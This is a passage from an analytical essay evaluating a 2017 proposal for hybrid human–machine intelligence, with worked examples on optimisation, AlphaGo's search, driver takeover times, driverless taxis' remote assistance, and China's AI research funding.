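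The article makes the same point in terms of optimisation, the search for the lowest value of a function. Many methods improve an initial guess in small steps. If the guess is poor, they can end in a local minimum, where the value is lower than at any nearby point but not the lowest overall. Intuition helps avoid this by supplying a better initial guess.

A small example shows how much depends on the guess. Take the function

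f(x) = x⁴ − 3x² + x.

Its graph has two valleys. One has its lowest point near x = 1.13, where f is about −1.07. The other is deeper, with a lowest point near x = −1.30, where f is about −3.51. Gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, repeatedly moves downhill by an amount proportional to the slope:

x_new = x − 0.01 · f′(x), where f′(x) = 4x³ − 6x + 1.

The same method settles at different points depending on where it starts. From x = 2, the slope is 21, so the first step leads to 1.79. The next two lead to about 1.66 and 1.57, and the process settles near 1.13, in the shallow valley. From x = −2, the slope is −19, so the first step leads to −1.81, and the process settles near −1.30, the global minimum.

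The ridge between the valleys is near x = 0.17, and any start to its left leads to the better result. An intuition can therefore be very rough and still be useful. A guess of x = −0.5, for example, is far from the answer but still leads to it. A start chosen at random between −2 and 2 succeeds about 54% of the time, so a consistently wrong intuition would be worse than none.

Computing power can replace intuition here, since five random starts would find the deeper valley about 98% of the time. But if a problem involves 100 such choices that must all be right together and can't be checked one at a time, the chance that a random start gets them all right is less than one in 10²⁶. The strongest part of the argument for intuition is that large problems of this kind need some guidance, but this doesn't settle whether the guidance has to come from a model of human thinking.

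### Are intuitive judgments more accurate?

Zheng and his co-authors also claim that people's intuitive judgments are, on average, more accurate than their other judgments. They cite *Insight solutions are correct more often than analytic solutions* (Salvi, Bricolo and colleagues, 2016), in which participants had 15 or 16 seconds to solve each of a series of short puzzles, such as finding one word that forms a compound with each of "crab", "pine" and "sauce" (the answer is "apple"). After answering, they reported whether the solution had come to them suddenly or by deliberate steps.

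Sudden solutions were right more often in all four experiments. In the language puzzles, 94% of them were correct, compared with 78% of the deliberate ones, according to *Trust Your Aha! Moments, Experiments Show They’re Probably Right*, an account by Frank Otto of Drexel University. In the visual puzzles, the figures were 78% and 42%. The participants were college students, and one experiment had only 38 of them, Scientific American reported. But *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving*, a larger study of more than 420 people, also found sudden answers right more often in three kinds of puzzle. In one kind, sudden answers were right 63% of the time and deliberate ones 38%. In the hardest, the figures were 38% and 19%, so most of the sudden answers were wrong too.

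Part of the difference comes from guessing. People working through a puzzle deliberately tended to guess before time ran out, while people waiting for a sudden solution tended to give no answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each approach solves 50 puzzles out of 100. If the sudden solver gives three wrong answers and leaves the rest blank, 50 of 53 answers are right, or 94%. If the deliberate solver makes 14 wrong guesses, 50 of 64 are right, or 78%. These percentages match what Salvi's team found in the language puzzles, even though both approaches solve the same number of puzzles in this example. Salvi and colleagues give a similar explanation, that a sudden solution appears only when the unconscious work is complete, whereas people can cut deliberate work short and guess.

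A more basic problem for the 2017 article is that the experiments studied insight, a sudden solution that often comes after being stuck. The article uses "intuition" to mean a fast first judgment that comes before reasoning. The two can conflict, as in a puzzle that Webb, Little and Cropper (2016) use in *Insight Is Not in the Problem*. Water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake on day 60. When do they cover half of it? Many people first think of day 30, but the insight is that the lake must be half covered one doubling before it is full, on day 59. Sternberg and Davidson's three processes also come from research on insight, in an article called "Insight in the gifted".

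The 2017 article's reference list includes famous evidence that intuition can fail. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned about discrimination, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the second option, which cannot be more likely than the first because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

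The benefit of insight also depends on the problem. Webb and her co-authors had students at the University of Melbourne rate the strength of their "Aha" feeling. Stronger feelings went with more right answers on riddles like the one about the lilies (a correlation of 0.50, where 1 is a perfect match) and on word puzzles (0.41). On problems that people can solve by systematic steps, the correlation was only 0.02. John Kounios, one of Salvi's co-authors, likewise recommends analysis for problems with a known method, such as arithmetic, and insight for those without one.

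This would suit Zheng, who wants intuition for problems without a known method. However, insight appears to be a poorer guide when a problem has no single right answer. In *The Aha! Glow*, McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues (2026) reanalysed diaries in which 53 professional writers and 45 physicists had recorded their most creative idea each day for two weeks. Participants rated the ideas from 1 to 7 at the time and again six months later. Writers initially rated their "Aha" ideas 1.12 points above their others, but the gap was only 0.26 six months later. For physicists, whose problems more often have a definite solution, it fell only from 0.82 to 0.65.

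An unrelated "Aha" can even make a statement seem true. McGuinness and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged claims such as "lithium is the lightest of metals", sometimes with the key word scrambled. People were more inclined to believe a claim after unscrambling the word, whether or not the claim was true, and the effect was strongest when they had felt an "Aha" on solving the anagram.

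The psychological evidence therefore supports some trust in sudden solutions to short puzzles with one right answer, which is a narrower claim than the 2017 article makes. Zheng wants machine intuition for open-ended situations, where the evidence for human intuition is weaker. A machine that imitated people faithfully might also reproduce their unjustified confidence, so the design depends heavily on the verifying component.

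### AlphaGo as machine intuition

The article's best example of machine intuition is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. In March 2016, less than a year before the article appeared, it beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions and roughly 250 possible moves at each turn (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026), so no computer can examine every line of play.

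AlphaGo used two neural networks to reduce the number of positions it had to search. The policy network picked out promising moves, and the value network estimated who was winning. A tree search then checked those moves by exploring possible continuations. Zheng and his co-authors read this as intuition followed by reasoning. Strong Go players also consider only a few moves and can sense that a position is good before they can explain why.

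*Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017) describes how DeepMind collected 28.4 million positions and moves by expert players from an online Go server and trained the policy network to predict the experts' moves. DeepMind then improved a copy of the network by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards, here by playing games against itself. The improved copy generated 30 million new positions from which the value network learned to predict the winner.

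A formula shows how a quick judgment guides the search without completely controlling it. At each position *s*, the program explores the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q is the average result of the continuations already explored after that move, and P is the probability that the policy network gave it. N(s) is the number of visits to the position, N(s, a) is the number of visits to the move, and *c* sets how much the program explores. The program tries moves with a high P early. As visits to a move accumulate, its bonus shrinks and Q has more influence on the choice.

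Suppose that *c* is 1 and that one move has P = 0.4 and keeps producing an average result of 0.5. An untried move starts with Q = 0. The search will first try it after about 30 visits to the position if the policy network gives it a probability of 0.1, but only after about 2,600 visits if the probability is 0.01. A low initial probability can therefore delay a good move for a long time, but the program will still try it if the search runs long enough.

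One of DeepMind's results fits Zheng's reading especially well. The original policy network, which imitated people, guided the search better than a copy improved through self-play, even though the copy was the stronger player on its own. DeepMind's team suggested in 2016 that this was because people consider a more varied set of promising moves. At that point, human experience seemed a valuable source of machine intuition.

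### AlphaGo Zero and learning without human games

Later in 2017, DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), it differed from AlphaGo in four ways. It started from random play, took only the stones on the board as input, used a single network both to propose moves and to judge positions, and did without rollouts, in which AlphaGo had played quickly to the end of a game to see who won. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that it beat the strongest earlier versions of AlphaGo and found previously unknown strategies.

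*Learning to Play* (2026) explains the training. The network starts with random weights, so its first judgments are worthless. It plays against itself, using tree search to choose each move. For every position, the program stores the search's preferences among the moves, π, and the eventual result of the game, *z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It then adjusts the network's own move probabilities, *p*, and its prediction of the result, *v*, to reduce

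(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. If the network predicted 0.2, the penalty is 0.64 after a win and 1.44 after a loss. The middle term penalises a difference between the network's initial move probabilities and those produced by the search. If the network gave two moves probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, but the search gave them 0.2 and 0.8, the penalty is 1.03. It would fall to 0.50 if the network matched the search. The last term keeps the weights, θ, from growing too large.

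The network thus learns to predict instantly what the search took much longer to find. The next search starts from these better predictions and produces better results for the network to learn from. In the 2017 article's account of problem solving, intuition comes before reasoning and prepares for it, but in AlphaGo Zero reasoning also creates the intuition.

AlphaGo Zero supports one part of Zheng's argument and undermines another. It still combined fast judgments with a search to check them, and its network was much weaker without the search, so the division of labour that Zheng and his co-authors admired was useful. However, the judgments didn't have to come from people or imitate theirs. The program learned by playing against itself, and its successor AlphaZero used the same method to reach superhuman strength in chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

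Even the search turns out to be unnecessary during training. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, describe QZero, which learns Go without human games and without looking ahead. Its single network estimates the value of every possible move. Leaving out a term that encourages varied play, the rule for updating the estimates is

Q(s, a) = r − Σ π(a′ | s′) · Q(s′, a′).

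The value of a move is its immediate reward minus the average value of the opponent's replies, because whatever is good for one player is bad for the other. The network's estimates are random at first, so learning from them would only spread the errors. Liu and Wang begin with an "ignition" stage in which the network learns directly from who won each game. After five months of training on seven graphics processors, QZero reached about AlphaGo's level, whereas AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips just to generate its practice games.

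Go is a favourable case, however, because its rules are exact, each game has a clear result, and a program can play as many games as it has time for. Zheng and his co-authors developed their framework for situations with none of these advantages. AlphaGo Zero shows that a machine can acquire good intuition without human examples when it can practise extensively and success is easy to measure, but it is little guide to what a machine needs when practice is limited or people disagree about what counts as success.

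### Built-in human models, or scale and reinforcement learning

The brain-inspired design remains part of the research programme. *Human–Machine Hybrid Augmented Intelligence*, the 2026 chapter from Zheng's university, divides the field into human-in-the-loop and brain-inspired systems and lists "Intuitive AI" among its keywords. But the most capable reasoning systems did not come from the brain-inspired design.

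Reasoning models are language models that write out extended working before they answer. Developers first train a very large network to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to make it better at solving problems. Liu and Wang call reinforcement learning "pivotal" to the reasoning of language models. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a clear public demonstration of this in January 2025 with a model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek took a model already trained on text, gave it problems whose answers a program could check, and rewarded correct answers. Although DeepSeek provided no human-written examples of reasoning at this stage, the model began to write longer solutions, recheck its steps and abandon approaches that weren't working.

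Several of the abilities in the 2017 framework thus appeared without the corresponding components. R1-Zero had no verifying component, but it learned to check its work because doing so earned more reward. A language model's immediate estimate of what to write next also functions somewhat like AlphaGo's policy network, since it makes a few continuations likely and thousands of others very unlikely. Reasoning models meet much of Definition 2 if it requires only the function, but little of it if it requires a design modelled on human cognition.

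R1-Zero is only partly comparable to AlphaGo Zero, because it was first trained on text that included human-written textbooks, arguments and worked solutions. Human ways of thinking therefore entered the system, as Zheng and his co-authors said they should, but through examples rather than a model that engineers built in. Neural networks also began as simplified models of nerve cells, and reinforcement learning owes a lot to the study of animals, so modern AI is brain-inspired in a loose sense. But these ideas are decades older than the 2017 article, so their success isn't evidence for its particular framework.

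The use of external memory in current AI systems gives Zheng's approach more support. Many systems now keep notes or documents in a store outside the network and retrieve them when needed, because the network's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Developers added these stores deliberately, much as Zheng and his co-authors recommended, though usually for practical reasons, and the stores don't much resemble the hippocampus.

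Causal understanding is harder to assess. In May 2025, early in the development of reasoning models, *Neural Brain* judged that causal inference, abstract thought and long-term memory "remain largely underdeveloped" in language models. The model that settled nine open mathematical conjectures for Khaitan and his co-authors in 2026 plainly had a considerable capacity for abstract thought. Right answers about physical events are less conclusive evidence of causal understanding, because a system can get them without a causal model. *CCRV-Bench* warns that a model may rely on what usually happens in similar scenes and neglect the evidence in the picture. For example, a model shown a glass tipping off a table may predict that the glass will break and overlook the cushion on the floor.

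A fair test of the 2017 design would be to train two systems with the same data and computing power, one with a built-in causal model and one without, and compare them on unfamiliar problems. The success of reasoning models is not such a test, because companies have spent far more on scale than anyone has on brain-inspired designs. It does show that a machine can reason well without a purpose-built model of human cognition.

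Zheng's case is strongest for machines that act in the physical world. A model can attempt a million mathematics problems and have a program check every answer, but a robot can't run a million physical trials to learn, for example, how mugs break. Built-in knowledge of objects and people would spare it many of those trials, although simulated practice might do the same. By 2017, Zheng's group had chosen the driverless car as its own physical test, and it designed a network for the car based on these ideas about attention and memory.

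## Self-driving cars as the test of shared control

A self-driving car needs most of the abilities Zheng called for in his 2017 proposal. It has to perceive a changing scene, anticipate what people will do and act within seconds. His institute has worked on intelligent vehicles since 2002, according to Xi'an Jiaotong University's *XJTU's unmanned intelligent vehicle wins fifth consecutive championship* (2024), and began with help for human drivers. Li, Zheng and Cheng's *Springrobot* (2004) described a prototype car for developing safety warnings, driver assistance and an automatic pilot for town and country roads. *Toward Intelligent Driver-Assistance and Safety Warning Systems* (2004), which Zheng co-wrote, also covered sensors and warnings for drivers.

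These aims give the person different jobs. A warning system monitors a human driver for mistakes, while an automatic pilot does the driving and leaves the person to monitor it, a task people do badly.

### Robotic cars in city traffic

The group built a series of robotic cars between 2009 and 2016. *A vision-centered multi-sensor fusing approach to self-localization and obstacle perception* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2017) reports on this work, including tests of one car, KUAFU-1, in real city traffic. The car combined a camera, its main sensor, with radar, satellite positioning and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A map of lanes and road edges let the car locate itself to within centimetres instead of metres.

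Detecting pedestrians was harder. The software often mistook other things for people, so Xue and colleagues added a height check. The computer calculates a figure's real height from its size in the image and its distance, then discards anything shorter than 0.8 metres or taller than 2.1 metres. They tested it on a short video with 427 labelled pedestrians. Measuring the distance with lidar raised precision, the share of detections that were correct, by up to 10% at settings that found more than 70% of the pedestrians.

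The check can fail on a steep hill, where the lidar points no longer line up with the image. If a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall is 20 metres away but the computer puts the distance at 30 metres, it calculates a height of 2.55 metres and discards the detection. Xue and colleagues show a real case in which the system wrongly discarded someone in front of the car. The 2017 loop would not help here, because discarding the detection also removes the reason for doubt.

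Xue and colleagues call the robotic car a good example of a hybrid AI system and cite Zheng's proposal. But the system they describe combines several sensors rather than a machine and a person.

### The Intelligent Vehicle Future Challenge

The National Natural Science Foundation of China launched a national contest for self-driving cars in 2009. The institute's car, Pioneer, came first in 2018, when 21 teams competed on an elevated expressway and on urban and rural roads, according to Xi'an Jiaotong University's *XJTU ranks first in “Future Challenge”* (2019). In 2020 the cars had to simulate a passenger service in real city traffic. Pioneer won again and took separate prizes for parking and for driving without satellite navigation, according to the university's *XJTU’s “Pioneer” unmanned vehicle wins championship in the 12th Future Challenge* (2020).

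Pioneer also won in 2023, when another car, Discovery, came third, according to the university's *XJTU's unmanned intelligent vehicle wins championship* (2023). In 2024 Pioneer won the real-traffic event in a contest with 76 teams. The university called the 2020 title its fourth in a row and the 2024 title its fifth, a count that excludes the 2023 win. The run ended in 2025, when a team from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) won, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent vehicle challenge explores multi-agent embodied interaction* (2025).

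These wins show that the group could build a car that performed well against Chinese competitors, but a two-day contest reveals little about how the car would handle rare dangers. Zheng also has ties to the contest's organisers. He co-wrote, with Wang and colleagues, *China's 12-Year Quest of Autonomous Vehicular Intelligence* (2021), the organisers' account of the contest and its testing methods, and his university lists him as president of the Chinese Association of Automation, which co-organised the 2025 event.

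The 2020 contest scored cars mainly on how efficiently they could provide their service independently, continuously and safely. A car that kept asking for help would have done badly, so Zheng's group was competing to make the driver unnecessary while he argued in print for keeping people in the loop. The 2024 contest also assessed interaction between people and cars.

### The brain-inspired driving network

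*Brain Inspired Cognitive Model with Attention for Self-Driving Cars* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), with Zheng as senior author, describes a working network based on some of his ideas. The team wanted to avoid the weaknesses of two existing methods. In one, engineers write detailed rules for using what the sensors detect, and the system can't learn for itself. In the other, a network learns to turn camera images directly into steering, but nobody can tell it where to go.

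Their system starts with three cameras, one for the car's own lane and one for each lane beside it. A convolutional neural network, which looks for visual patterns by applying the same small filters across an image, reduces each picture to five numbers. Four describe where the lane's edges would meet the top and bottom of the picture, and the fifth gives the height in the picture of any obstacle in that lane.

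Simple geometry turns these numbers into distances. On a flat road, the distance to an obstacle is

distance = f · H / (y − y₀),

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, H is its height above the road, y is the obstacle's row in the picture and y₀ is the row of the horizon. If f is 160 and H is 1.5 metres, an obstacle eight rows below the horizon is 30 metres away. One three rows below is 80 metres away, and one two rows below is 120 metres away. An error of a single row is therefore minor for nearby obstacles but serious for distant ones.

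The next step is to build a version of the cognitive map from Zheng's 2017 proposal. The map combines the lane and obstacle measurements with the car's own state, such as its speed, and directions from the navigation system. A few hand-written traffic rules then determine the car's intention. If the directions are to stay in lane and the lane is clear, the car stays. If something is too close, the car moves left if that lane is clear, or right if only the right lane is clear. If neither is clear, it brakes.

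This map is much simpler than the one in the 2017 proposal. Chen and colleagues define it to include pedestrians, traffic lights and the relationships between objects, but the version they built contains lane edges and at most one obstacle per camera. It has no causal model of what other drivers might do or why.

Memory comes from a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence and carries information forward from one step to the next. The network receives the last 20 maps. At each step it updates its memory, c, roughly as follows:

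new c = (forget gate × old c) + (input gate × new information).

Each gate is a learned value between 0 and 1. With a forget gate of 0.99, about 82% of an old item remains after 20 steps, compared with 12% at 0.9. Chen and colleagues call this selection of useful memories "attention". The network's final output is a steering angle, and separate traffic rules set the speed.

For training and testing, Chen and colleagues recorded more than ten hours of driving in varied weather and light with a converted Chery Tiggo, a Chinese sport utility vehicle. Human drivers rarely let a car point far off course, so the recordings contained few examples of how to recover. The team created more of these examples by altering the images to simulate other viewpoints. This brought the collection to 146,980 images, and they labelled 43,621 by hand.

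The first test measured how well the system found free road. The F₁ score combines precision with recall, which here is the share of free pixels that the system found. A perfect score is 100%. The system scored 98.95% on highways, 97.66% at night and 97.37% in rain and snow. Its lowest score was 95.59%, for the lane to the left on a highway.

Chen and colleagues also compared its detection of lane edges with an earlier method by Nan, Zheng and others. The figures are the percentage of detected edges that were correct:

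| Scene | 2017 network | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Moderate urban traffic | 96.2 | 97.7 |
| Heavy urban traffic | 96.1 | 95.4 |
| Difficult lighting | 95.8 | 100.0 |
| Night | 90.7 | 99.4 |
| Rain and snow | 87.1 | 47.3 |

The network did far better in rain and snow and ran about three to six times as fast, but it did clearly worse at night. Even in rain and snow, about one in eight of the edges it detected was wrong.

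The evidence on steering is weaker. Chen and colleagues tested steering only in a simulator, on a two-lane road at around 40 km/h with obstacles 50 to 200 metres ahead. The network followed a smoother path than an earlier system and stayed close to the ideal curve, but they had supplemented the network's training data with driving data from the same simulator.

Chen and colleagues call human–computer collaboration a guiding idea, but in their system this means the network learns from human drivers. A person can also tell the car where to go. The network does not output its confidence in a steering angle or prompt a person for help, so it implements much more of the brain-inspired half of Zheng's proposal than of the half that keeps a person in the loop.

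### Why a handover can come too late

In 2017, Zheng and his co-authors proposed that the car and driver share control. The car drives in simple conditions, the driver takes over in complex ones, and each can correct the other. For example, the car might steer back into its lane when a drowsy driver drifts, and the driver might overrule the car when a police officer waves traffic through a red light.

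This resembles the loop that refers doubtful medical images to a doctor, except that an image can wait. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second, when it detects something it can't identify 150 metres ahead and asks the driver to take over. If the driver brakes after *t* seconds and the car slows by 6 metres per second every second, it needs

27.8 · t + 27.8² / (2 · 6) metres

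to stop. The second term, the braking distance, is about 64 metres. A driver who was already watching the road and brakes after 1.5 seconds stops in 106 metres, with 44 to spare. A driver who was reading a message and needs five seconds has covered 139 metres before braking, and hits the obstacle at about 91 km/h.

The car in this example should have braked by itself, since it could have stopped in 64 metres. Asking the person was dangerous because the car kept going at full speed while it waited for an answer. At 40 km/h the same five-second delay would have been harmless, because the car would have needed only about 66 metres to stop, including the distance travelled during the delay.

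An earlier warning helps, but to give the driver seven seconds before braking at 100 km/h, the car must detect the problem from about 260 metres away. A low confidence score for the present scene comes too late, so the car has to predict its confidence score several seconds ahead.

### Experiments on takeover times

Simulator studies suggest that five seconds is a realistic delay. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 people supervise a simulated car at 70 miles per hour (113 km/h) and asked them to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and were slower and less consistent when they had been reading. A car at that speed travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. The range shows how widely drivers differ, but people react faster in an emergency, so the longest times don't show how quickly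 those drivers could take over.

Drivers can take over from the car quickly without being fully in control. In *Take over!* (2013), Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with less time decided sooner but generally drove less well. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers who had been looking away needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after taking back the wheel.

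The same problem occurred outside the simulator in March 2018, when an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. America's National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her. It sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact, and the safety driver, who had been looking down at a phone, took the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. The changing classifications were the kind of uncertainty that ought to trigger a request for human help.

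*New research paradigms and agenda of human factors science* (2022), a Chinese review of how people work with intelligent machines, identifies designs that leave the person "out of the loop" as an important cause of accidents. It recommends that the car monitor the driver's condition and intentions while the driver keeps track of what the car is doing. This would help fill a gap in the 2017 loop, which accounts for the machine's confidence but not the person's readiness. The review also recommends that people keep final control, remotely if necessary, and expects shared driving to remain the norm for a long time.

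### Driverless taxis in late 2026

That forecast is already out of date for taxis in some cities. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Its service reached 14 American cities in September 2026, as Compton reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). It had roughly 4,000 cars in October and reportedly planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*.

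California's regulator recorded 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Nearly half the miles were driven without a passenger, which is a commercial problem, but those miles still count as driving experience. Across all its cities, Waymo adds about 50 million autonomous miles every three months (El Español, 2026, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*).

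China has similar services. The largest, Apollo Go, belongs to the internet company Baidu, which reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides in the third quarter of 2025 and a peak of more than 250,000 a week that October. By late 2025, driverless taxis were an established business in Zheng's own country too.

The best evidence on safety comes from Waymo. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for the company, compared 56.7 million miles of its driverless travel with human driving in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that seemed to cause serious injury or death. Such crashes are rare, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but the difference is large. Chinese operators have published much less that outsiders can check.

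Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Waymo's cars now drive at a rate of 200 million miles a year, so if they were only as safe as the US average, they would be involved in 2.4 deaths a year on average, but would still have about a 9% chance of a year with none.

A good average can also hide particular weaknesses. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off, which an attentive person behind the wheel could have prevented by braking.

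### What remote staff do

Waymo's cars still get help from people in unusual situations. The company explained in 2024 that a car can send a question to a remote worker, who sees its camera images and might, for example, tell it which lanes are closed or suggest a path. The car keeps control throughout and can reject the suggestion. Early in 2026, Waymo told the American senator Ed Markey that it had about 70 of these workers on duty at any time for around 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

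That ratio works only if few cars need help at once. Suppose each of the 3,000 cars needs help once an hour and each request takes an assistant one minute. That would keep 50 assistants busy, so 70 would be enough. If the rate tripled, 9,000 requests would arrive each hour, but 70 assistants could handle only 4,200, so the queue would grow by 4,800 an hour.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But some cars first requested confirmation from a person, and so many requests came at once that the answers were delayed and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Zheng's 2017 human-in-the-loop model treats each doubtful case separately, but cars with the same software tend to need help at the same time and for the same reason.

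Chinese rules require more people than Waymo's system does. The transport ministry's 2023 guidelines let fully autonomous taxis operate with remote safety officers instead of one on board if the city government agrees, but call for at least one officer for every three cars. Baidu has also developed equipment that lets its staff drive a car remotely. This gives people more direct control than they have in Waymo's system, though a remote driver would face the same handover problem if the car needed help at high speed.

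Driverless taxis show that a car in city traffic doesn't need a person on board to take over in complex situations. This doesn't refute the narrower idea that a machine should ask a person for help when it is unsure, which Waymo's cars do every day. They avoid the late handover because they must be able to slow down or stop safely without waiting for an answer.

The person now supervises the car and has lost some authority over it. In Zheng's version of shared driving, person and machine can each correct the other at any moment. A Waymo assistant mostly responds to the car's requests for help, and so has little chance to stop the car when its software makes a high-confidence mistake, such as driving past a school bus. People can still correct such a mistake by changing the software or withdrawing the fleet, but only after someone has noticed it.

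## How hybrid-augmented intelligence became a state research programme

Hybrid-augmented intelligence reached Chinese policy through the Chinese Academy of Engineering, whose consulting projects included "Strategic Research on Artificial Intelligence 2.0 in China". Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist and former president of Zhejiang University, proposed and led the project, according to the publisher's description of *Research on the Fundamentals and Applications of the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, his book of the project's results.

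### The "AI 2.0" project

Pan published his case for AI 2.0 in December 2016. He reviewed several earlier disappointments, including Japan's "fifth-generation" computer, which had cost $850 million by 1992 without a technical breakthrough, and Cyc, an American attempt to write down all of human common sense by hand. He concluded that AI had failed when it didn't suit the information environment of its time. The internet, sensors and large data sets had since changed that environment, so he expected a new stage of AI.

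He recommended five directions for China: AI based on big data; crowd intelligence, which organises large numbers of people over the internet; cross-media intelligence, which combines text, images and sound; human–machine hybrid-augmented intelligence; and autonomous systems such as driverless vehicles.

Pan favoured the hybrid direction because he thought machines might surpass people in specialised fields but were unlikely to do so in general intelligence within the next 60 years. Meanwhile, people and computers could achieve more together than separately, for example in surgery or driving. In this argument, people make up for what machines can't yet do. Ten years later, the 60-year estimate looks much too long, which weakens the argument considerably.

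In early 2017, *Frontiers of Information Technology & Electronic Engineering*, whose editor-in-chief was Pan, devoted an issue to AI 2.0. The issue contained surveys of the other four directions and the article on robotic cars by Zheng's colleague Xue Jianru. Zheng's survey of hybrid-augmented intelligence followed in the next issue.

### The national plan of July 2017

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set goals up to 2030 and included all five of Pan's directions. The hybrid direction is easy to miss in English because DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) variously calls it "hybrid enhanced", "blended and enhanced" and "human-machine blended" intelligence.

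The State Council wanted "important progress" in the five directions by 2020. For 2030 it wanted "major breakthroughs" in a slightly different set: brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence. Hybrid intelligence also has an entry in each of the plan's three technical lists:

| List in the plan | Position | What the hybrid entry includes |
|---|---|---|
| Basic theories | 3rd of 8 | People in the loop, brain–machine coordination, intuitive reasoning, causal models, associative memory, knowledge evolution |
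| Key technologies | 4th of 8 | Cognitive computing frameworks, shared driving, online learning |
| Support platforms | 3rd of 5 | Supercomputing centres, "human-in-the-loop" driving systems, industrial risk assessment, security at nuclear power plants |

The plan's theory entry covers both halves of Zheng's 2017 proposal, the person in the loop and the machine with a built-in cognitive model. The State Council was more ambitious than Pan. It asked for hybrid systems "where learning and reflection approach or exceed human intelligence levels", and in the technology section it asked for some of them to be "autonomous". Hybrid-augmented intelligence in this plan therefore included powerful AI, and a system could count as hybrid without a person supervising it.

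The State Council dealt with safety mostly elsewhere in the plan. It wanted AI development to be "safe, reliable, and controllable", and called for accountability rules and an ethical framework for collaboration between people and computers. It did not require every AI system to include a person who could overrule it.

### What the science ministry paid for

The plan led to a national research fund, for which China's Ministry of Science and Technology published calls for proposals. The first, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南* (2018), set a budget of 870 million yuan for 16 research tasks. That averages about 54 million yuan per task, though the guide doesn't divide the money by task.

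Task 1.6 was human-in-the-loop hybrid-augmented intelligence. Applicants had to model tasks, surroundings and human behaviour, and develop ways to evaluate hybrid systems. They also had to closely couple machine intelligence with people's ability to analyse complex problems, to avoid "decision risks and system loss of control" (决策风险和系统失控).

The ministry attributes this danger to the limitations of AI technology, although it sounds like the fear that a very capable AI might escape human control. A car that swerves because it has misread a shadow fits the ministry's description better than a machine that outwits its operators. Better technology would reduce the danger of such errors, but it could increase the danger of losing control of a very capable AI.

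The ministry issued guides with the same title for 2020 (560 million yuan for 22 tasks), 2021 (534 million for 21 tasks) and 2022 (472 million for 16 tasks). The four calls had a combined budget of 2.436 billion yuan, which covered the whole AI programme. Hybrid-augmented intelligence was one of the programme's five main directions throughout.

The 2020 guide shows how the ministry turned the idea into specific projects. One task was a "safe and trustworthy" system in which a driver and a car share control. Unlike the 2017 loop, it took account of the driver's readiness. Applicants had to measure how accurately the car could judge the driver's condition and predict the driver's intentions, and how quickly it could work out who should have control in an emergency. They could propose their own targets for these measures. The ministry did set a number for drivers' opinions of the system, which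 had to average above eight out of ten for predictability and satisfaction. (A driver may of course be satisfied with a car that hands over too late, as long as nothing goes wrong during the test.)

Another task was to develop software to help doctors interpret tumour scans. The ministry asked researchers to model the machine's uncertainty and use it to improve the division of work between doctor and machine, an approach close to Zheng's loop. But the ministry also required doctors to adopt the system's output more than 90% of the time. If such a system were right in 85 cases out of 100, doctors could reach that target only by accepting wrong advice in more than five. The target encourages the automation bias that a human check should guard against. The ministry did require pathology results for every case, so researchers could at least find the mistakes.

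A third task applied hybrid intelligence to online education, with virtual teaching assistants and trials with about ten thousand students at at least 20 schools. The 2020 guide also funded basic theory on intuitive reasoning and causal analysis, so the brain-inspired half of Zheng's hybrid-augmented intelligence received support too.

### Autonomous machines in the same programme

The same calls paid for machines that work with less human involvement. In 2018 the ministry funded perception and control for unmanned vehicles on land, at sea, in the air and in space, and robots that learn delicate assembly work. In 2020 it wanted household robots that improve through practice, and a swarm of at least 100 unmanned machines that could plan and make decisions for themselves in work such as disaster relief. Applicants had to run at least three kinds of safety test on the swarm.

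The national plan includes unmanned ships, aircraft and factories, and calls for AI to support military command and defence equipment. The state funded both machine autonomy and hybrid-augmented intelligence rather than choosing between them, and neither the plan nor the calls make the hybrid programme responsible for supervising the autonomous one.

### Committees, a laboratory and a wider field

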